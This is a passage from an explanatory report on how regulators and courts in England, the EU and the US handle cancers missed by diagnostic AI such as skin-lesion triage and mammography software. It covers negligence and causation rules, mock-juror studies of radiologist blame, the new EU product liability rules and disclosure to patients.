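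Several of the proposals would make a device certificate more like a doctor's licence. Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up* describes an "L plate" system, named after the sign on a learner driver's car, in which clinicians would try out a new model under close supervision before wider use. The regulator would monitor products continuously, remove those that stopped working well and penalise developers who fell short. Patients could gain a right to know when AI is involved in their care.

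A probationary period works better for doctors than it would for software that looks for rare cancers. A supervisor can question a trainee about their reasoning in every case, including the ones they got right. The supervisor has to judge the software mostly by its errors, and a single hospital sees too few of them to do that.

The commission also wants manufacturers to agree some future changes with the regulator in advance. Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* notes that the FDA already allows such plans. A plan might permit a retrained model if it reached a fixed sensitivity on stored images. It would have to cover the threshold as well as the model, since a new version can change the scoring scale, as happened with one tuberculosis product. Mills & Reeve's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) adds that the commission proposed authorising products in stages. The MHRA will test some of these ideas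 in AI Airlock, its programme for trying out regulatory approaches on real products. The programme has £1.2 million a year until 2029, according to the MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026).

The reform hasn't settled how much a machine may do alone. Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare* reports that one of the main findings from the 761 responses to the commission's call for evidence was that AI should support clinical decisions and not replace them. DERM's autonomous use already conflicts with that view. New device rules wouldn't by themselves change the radiation regulations, so a trained person would still have to evaluate each mammogram even if a product had passed every stage of authorisation.

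## Who answers for a missed disease

Software has no legal personality, so a patient whose cancer it missed has to claim against a person or an organisation. The possible defendants are the clinician who read the image, the hospital or screening programme that arranged the reading, and the manufacturer of any software involved.

### What the patient has to prove

The usual claim against a clinician is negligence. The patient must show that the clinician owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of care and so caused foreseeable harm. The standard is the conduct the law expects of a reasonably competent clinician in the circumstances, so missing a cancer isn't automatically negligent. In England, the clinician has a good defence if a responsible body of colleagues would have read the image the same way.

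*Error and discrepancy in radiology* notes that once someone has pointed out an abnormality, jurors can see it too, and they struggle to excuse a trained radiologist who didn't. This hindsight bias matters because most claims against radiologists are about missed or wrong diagnoses. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* describes an analysis of nearly 400,000 malpractice cases, in which 71.3% of radiology claims involved diagnostic errors, compared with 27.6% in other specialties. Payments in recent radiology cases averaged about $344,000.

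Screening readers may face a stricter test. In *Morrissey v HSE* (2020), a woman with cervical cancer sued Ireland's health service and two laboratories that had reported her smears as clear. The Irish Supreme Court accepted expert evidence that a competent screener clears a smear only with "absolute confidence". A mammogram reader who followed that rule would have to recall far more women than English readers do now, so courts might not apply the rule to breast screening.

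A hospital answers for its employees' negligence. It can also be negligent itself, for instance by buying unsuitable software, photographing lesions with a phone the manufacturer hasn't approved, or ignoring signs that the software has started to miss cancers. Sometimes it also has a non-delegable duty, meaning it stays responsible for work it gives to a contractor. On this basis, the Irish court held the health service responsible for errors by the private laboratories.

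The patient can sue a manufacturer for negligence or under product liability law. Product liability is strict, so the patient has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused harm, but not that anyone was careless. It is hard to decide what counts as a defect, because even software that performs exactly as described misses some cancers. A single missed melanoma therefore doesn't show that the software is defective.

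### Whether earlier detection would have helped

The patient also has to show that the mistake made a difference. In screening, this means proving that the disease was already visible in the image, that flagging it would have led to treatment, and that treatment at that point would have given a better result. A patient whose interval cancer grew after the mammogram cannot prove the first point.

Courts usually decide on the balance of probabilities, so they treat anything more than 50% likely as proved. Suppose a year's delay lowers the ten-year survival rate for a melanoma from 90% to 60%. Of 100 such patients, 40 die within ten years instead of 10. If the delay saved nobody, it caused 30 of the 40 deaths, so there is a 75% chance that earlier treatment would have prevented a given patient's death. If the tumour was already advanced and the delay lowers survival from 50% to 40%, 60 patients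 die instead of 50. The delay caused only 10 of those 60 deaths, or 17%, so a bereaved family would lose unless it had evidence specific to the patient.

English law can deny a patient compensation even after a serious loss. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a GP had told a man that a lymphoma under his arm was a harmless lump. The resulting delay reduced his chance of surviving ten years without disease from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim because he would probably not have been cured anyway, and refused to compensate him for the lost chance. Many American states do compensate for lost chances. Massachusetts, for example, multiplies the full damages by the percentage points lost, so he would have received 17% of them.

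Patients can also claim for treatment that earlier detection would have spared them, such as more extensive surgery. But some missed cancers, such as most basal cell carcinomas, would support only a small claim because delay often makes little difference.

### One melanoma in three arrangements

Suppose a GP refers a woman with an early melanoma. The skin service discharges her, and 14 months later the cancer has spread to her lymph nodes, which prompt removal would probably have prevented. Her possible claims depend on who or what cleared her:

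| | United States | England | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dermatologist overrules a correct AI flag | Mainly the dermatologist | The hospital, for its employee | The dermatologist or hospital |
| A dermatologist approves a wrong AI discharge | The dermatologist, perhaps also the hospital and manufacturer | The hospital, perhaps also the manufacturer | The dermatologist or hospital, and the manufacturer if the software was defective |
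| The AI discharges her alone | The hospital and manufacturer | The hospital, perhaps even without fault | The manufacturer if the software was defective, and the hospital if it was at fault |

The table applies general rules because no reported judgment in these jurisdictions appears to decide who is liable when screening software wrongly clears a patient. In England, the best guide is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers backed by the Ministry of Justice. 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) notes that few cases in this area have reached the courts. The taskforce's statement isn't law, but English judges have adopted its earlier statements on other technologies, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*.

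#### Overruling a correct flag

In the first arrangement, the software flagged the lesion, so the manufacturer is unlikely to be liable. The woman has to show that a competent dermatologist would not have judged the lesion harmless. Overruling the software isn't negligent in itself, because most of its flags are false alarms and the service relies on dermatologists to dismiss them.

The flag still makes the case harder to defend. A dermatologist can normally argue that the melanoma is obvious only in hindsight, but here the hospital has a record that the machine flagged the lesion before the discharge.

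#### Approving a wrong discharge

In the second arrangement, the dermatologist can argue that the melanoma must have been hard to recognise, since the machine missed it too. The woman can reply that the hospital pays for clinician review because the machine makes mistakes. Automation bias explains why the dermatologist followed the machine, but it may not excuse the dermatologist, because a competent reviewer should know about this bias.

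American manufacturers can often meet their duty to warn of a device's risks by telling the doctor instead of the patient, so the manufacturer would point to the instructions it gave the dermatologist. In England, a developer may owe patients a duty of care if it knew or should have known that its software's errors were likely, harmful and hard for radiologists to detect, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a summary of the taskforce's statement. The Nottingham experiment provides evidence that such errors are hard to detect in mammography, because experienced readers missed more cancers when they could see the results of software that had missed them.

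Skin Analytics offers reviews by its own dermatologists. If one of them approved the discharge, the woman might have a claim against the company for the dermatologist's negligence as well as for a defect in DERM.

#### Discharge by the machine alone

In the third arrangement, no dermatologist made a decision about the woman's lesion. To prove negligence, she would have to show that the hospital was at fault in how it chose, set up or supervised the software. The taskforce considers that failing to oversee an AI system's output is likely to be negligent. But NICE allows DERM to discharge patients without clinician review, so a hospital that followed all of NICE's conditions would have a strong defence.

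Her claim could fail on causation even if the hospital had broken those conditions. Suppose she has brown skin, and the hospital omitted the clinician review that NICE requires. She would have to show that a reviewer would probably have caught the melanoma. In the German melanoma study, dermatologists recognised only 41% of the melanomas that the software missed, which is below the 50% she needs. NICE's estimate for DERM implies 60%. A court would give more weight to what experts could see in her own photograph, but these figures show that proving the omission might not be enough.

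A non-delegable duty would help the woman avoid this problem. The taskforce thinks an NHS trust could be liable for a fault in another company's diagnostic tool even if the trust took every reasonable step to keep patients safe. The trust would pay her and then seek a contribution from the developer, but she would still need to show that the tool was at fault. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that the final statement expanded the discussion of non-delegable duties.

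In the United States, liability also depends on how the device reached the market. Under *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), patients can't bring most state-law claims over the safety of a device that the FDA approved through its most demanding process. This limit generally doesn't apply to devices that the FDA clears because they resemble existing products, and most imaging software reached the market this way. States differ on whether software counts as a product.

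A hospital that used a general-purpose chatbot to discharge a patient would be in a weaker position. The taskforce thinks the developer of a general model is unlikely to owe a duty of care for uses it couldn't foresee or that nobody had tested properly. The hospital would then have no specialised manufacturer to share the damages with.

Refusing to use AI doesn't necessarily protect clinicians from liability. The taskforce suggests that a radiologist could sometimes be negligent for not using a system that could have detected a patient's cancer. A&O Shearman's lawyers expect liability only where the choice of tool could have made a major difference to the outcome. Such a claim would be difficult to win today for skin lesions, where the evidence on AI's accuracy is mixed.

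### How mock jurors assign blame

Because so few real cases exist, researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented ones. In 2025, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues published an experiment in which 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest, and decided whether the radiologist was liable. 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* describes who was eligible to take part.

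The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions. One version didn't mention AI. In the others, the AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and participants either did or didn't learn how often the AI made mistakes.

Participants blamed the radiologist more for missing an abnormality when the AI had found it than when the AI had missed it too. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) quotes Bernstein as saying that radiologists could be worse off in such a case than if they had not used AI. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that learning the AI's error rate made participants more lenient.

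The relevant error rate depends on how the clinician and the machine divide the work. A dermatologist who overruled a flag would want the jury to know how many flags are false alarms, while a reviewer who approved a wrong discharge would want the jury to know how rarely the machine's all-clears are wrong. That second figure makes trusting the all-clears look reasonable, but it doesn't excuse a reviewer whose job was to find the wrong ones.

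In March 2026, the same researchers published an experiment in *Nature Health* about the order of reading. All 282 participants read about a patient with signs of a stroke. The AI correctly flagged the patient's brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleeding. The patient then received a blood thinner, which made the bleed worse and caused permanent brain damage.

In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then with it, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. Participants sided with the patient in 106 of 142 cases (75%) after one reading and 74 of 140 (53%) after two, according to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*. These counts give a difference of 22 percentage points, with a confidence interval of about 11 to 33.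 The rate after two readings was close to the rate without AI in the earlier experiment, as reported in AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026).

AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may reward deliberate judgement and see a single reading as passive deference to the AI. But the radiologist in the single-reading version disagreed with the AI, so he or she had not deferred to it. Participants may instead have given credit for looking twice. The experiment can't separate the effect of a second look from the effect of the order of the readings, because no version described a radiologist who looked twice with the AI's result visible both times.

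Reading the image before seeing the AI's recommendation may also protect radiologists in court more than it protects patients. In Pesapane's experiment, wrong AI recommendations misled radiologists almost as often when they had read the image first as when they had not.

The results would apply only roughly to a real trial. Participants read a short story, without hearing opposing experts or discussing the case with other jurors. The patient's injury and its cause were certain, although lawyers often fight hardest over causation. The story also involved an emergency brain scan, whereas in screening a reader clears hundreds of people and the harm appears months later. The AI was always right in the 2026 experiment, so the experiment can't show whether reading the scan first would reduce blame when the AI had also missed the finding.

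#### Do court experts judge differently?

Lay jurors don't decide malpractice cases in Germany. Judges do, and they usually rely on an independent doctor whom the court has appointed. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, tested whether German doctors would judge a colleague differently from laypeople. They reused a story from Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, about a patient harmed by chemotherapy. In some versions, the AI recommended the standard dose, and in others a non-standard one. The doctor either accepted or rejected the advice, and participants rated how reasonable the decision was from 1 to 7. These are the average ratings when the AI had recommended standard care:

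| | Doctor accepted the advice | Doctor rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,202 US adults | 5.45 | 4.74 |
| 248 German doctors | 6.03 | 5.31 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.73 |

When the AI recommended non-standard care, all three groups rated accepting and rejecting the advice similarly. The German doctors were more lenient than the laypeople overall, but they also disapproved of a colleague who rejected standard advice.

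The study is less close to screening than Bernstein's because it concerned choosing a dose rather than interpreting an image. The researchers also excluded almost half of the US adults and over a third of the German doctors for reasons such as failing attention checks, though they had set the criteria in advance. Even so, both lines of research suggest that a clinician takes a legal risk by disagreeing with a machine that turns out to be right. In skin triage, this risk gives dermatologists a reason to stop dismissing false alarms, which would lead to more appointments and biopsies for healthy patients.

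### The EU's new product rules

Product liability may be the most useful route for a patient in the third arrangement. The EU's newly rewritten rules, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), count software as a product. A patient can claim from the manufacturer of a defective product without proving carelessness. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

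A court judging this considers the product's labelling and instructions, its foreseeable uses and any ability to keep learning after its sale. If the product is meant to prevent damage, the court also considers any failure to do so, which could help the woman with melanoma. The manufacturer would answer that nobody is entitled to expect a machine to catch every cancer, especially if the instructions give its sensitivity. She would have a better case if she could show that the software had become less accurate after an update, or that it worked worse on the hospital's phone than advertised.

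Patients rarely have such evidence, so the Directive makes it easier to get and reduces what they need to prove. If her claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant material, which might include the score for her lesion, the threshold and the results of earlier tests. The court presumes a defect in any of these situations:

- The manufacturer doesn't disclose relevant evidence.
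- The product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm during ordinary or foreseeable use.

If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she can also succeed by showing that a defect is likely. The court can presume causation on the same basis. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions, for instance by showing that the software was as accurate as promised on lesions like hers.

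The manufacturer owes her the same amount even if a dermatologist also made a mistake, which matters in the second arrangement. It can't exclude its liability to her by contract. It can escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect, though member states may restrict this defence. A later, more accurate version doesn't by itself make the old one defective.

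A hospital can become the software's legal manufacturer if it substantially modifies the software outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it into service. Setting the threshold within the range in the instructions probably wouldn't count as a substantial modification, but setting it outside that range to lower sensitivity and save appointments might.

#### When the new rules apply

The Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that the old 1985 rules still govern earlier products. If software that a hospital installed by that date misses a cancer in 2027, the patient may therefore have to rely on the old rules, under which it was unclear whether software without a physical product was covered.

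Each country must also put the Directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that, with less than four months left before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Germany followed in October, and its law lets courts demand evidence from third parties such as suppliers and regulators, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). As of early December, Ireland had not published a draft law.

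The Directive doesn't make it easier to prove that a clinician or hospital was negligent. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive for fault-based claims in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules, while centre-right members said the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Italy has acted on its own, and since 30 September 2026 people harmed by an AI system there have been able to seek disclosure of evidence, benefit from a presumption of causation and claim directly from the liability insurer, according to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*.

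England's strict liability law, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, rarely covers software that isn't part of a physical object. The Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation, which opened in October 2026, proposes covering software and AI, and letting courts presume a defect where evidence is exceptionally hard to obtain. The final report is due in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to change the law. According to CMS's *Transposition Time Updates*, Northern Ireland must follow the EU Directive in the meantime. A patient in Belfast could therefore have a claim against a manufacturer that a patient in Birmingham wouldn't.

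### Manufacturers that accept liability

A manufacturer can also accept liability by contract, as the maker of the autonomous eye test IDx-DR does. The American Medical Association, the largest organisation of US doctors, adopted a policy in 2019 that developers of autonomous systems must accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses, because they are best placed to manage it. The association has an interest in moving liability away from its members, but its argument is sound. A clinic that buys an autonomous system can't inspect or retrain the model, but the manufacturer can reduce errors and spread the cost of the remaining ones over every patient.

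The company usually makes such a promise in a contract with the clinic, so it may protect the doctor without giving the patient any new right. The promise may also exclude cases where staff didn't follow the instructions, and it is worth little if the company has neither insurance nor the money to pay claims.

Cost may explain why some manufacturers hesitate. If a machine missed 30 cancers in 10,000 referred lesions, as in the earlier calculation for DERM, and one in 20 of those misses led to a payment of £200,000, the total would be £300,000, or £30 a lesion. Skin Analytics charges the same amount for a DERM assessment. The true figures could be far lower, particularly if most missed cancers grow slowly. An eye test such as IDx-DR has an advantage because most of the cases it misses are moderate and patients should soon have another test.

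### Whether a reviewer only absorbs the blame

Adding a reviewer may protect the manufacturer and hospital more than it protects patients. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares people in the reviewer's position to the part of a car that collapses in a crash, because they take the blame when a system they barely controlled fails. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. Public attention focused on the pilots' errors, although automation had left them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

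A dermatologist who reviews DERM's discharges is in a similar position. For every 10,000 referred lesions, a reviewer who performs as well as NICE expects would approve the discharge of 12 people with cancer. The reviewer didn't choose the threshold or the camera and may not control how many cases they have to review, but a patient's lawyer would find the reviewer's name on the discharge.

In a European survey that *Radiologist burnout* cites, 41% of radiologists expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing that responsibility with the manufacturer.

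The best argument for holding a clinician responsible is that patients need a particular person who must explain what happened. A clinician has to answer the patient's questions and, if necessary, the regulator's. A company may respond through its lawyers, and a hospital may say only that the software met its specification.

There is good reason to have a named clinician answer for missed disease, but that person doesn't have to be the reviewer. A hospital could name the clinician who approved the threshold, follows the results and can stop the machine from clearing cases on its own. That clinician could explain why the service accepted a certain number of missed cancers, which a reviewer can't. Reviewers should still answer for lesions that a competent colleague would have caught under the same conditions. Hidden test cases would help show what competent colleagues catch. If they usually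 recognise only 60% of the cancers that the machine misses, one miss by a reviewer is weak evidence of negligence.

### Telling patients

Patients can also expect honesty before any harm occurs. In England, doctors must tell patients about risks and alternatives that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant, a rule the Supreme Court set out in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Many patients would probably want to know that no clinician will look at their photograph, that a few cleared lesions in every 1,000 turn out to be cancer, and how long they would wait to see a dermatologist instead. The taskforce also thinks that professionals who don't tell clients about the use of AI may breach their duty. Even if a patient consents to the use of a machine, the hospital must still use it carefully.

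Deciding what to tell patients is harder when the clinician and the machine disagree. *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, an experiment on lung cancer screening, cites evidence that patients want to be told about the use of AI and asked for their consent, but notes that no standard format exists for reporting it. The researchers expect people at high risk to find it especially hard to accept a radiologist's reassurance when the AI's assessment is more worrying. If a skin service told patients about every flag the clinician dismissed, many healthy people would worry and some would ask for a biopsy. If it told nobody, a patient who later developed cancer could reasonably feel deceived. A sensible compromise is to explain before the test that the machine raises many false alarms, and to give patients the full record if they ask.

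Manufacturers must report serious incidents to regulators, but when software misses a cancer while performing as certified, they can argue that the miss was expected and therefore isn't a malfunction. If every hospital treats its own misses as expected, nobody may notice that there are too many. Hospitals should therefore report all missed cancers to one national body, with the software version and the type of phone or scanner, so that the body can compare the total with the number expected.

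English hospitals also have a legal duty of candour, which requires them to tell patients about serious safety incidents and apologise. In Ireland, the cervical screening programme reviewed old smears from women who later developed cancer, but did not tell most of them what the reviews had found. This became public in 2018, and the scandal led to a public inquiry and many lawsuits, including Morrissey's.

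A skin service may never know that it has a missed melanoma to disclose, because it finds out only if it traces the patients it discharged. It can explain the miss only if it has kept the photograph, the score, the threshold and the software version. Keeping these records also helps a careful hospital defend itself. According to the taskforce, English courts can treat a patient's evidence more generously if the defendant's failure to keep records contributed to the uncertainty.
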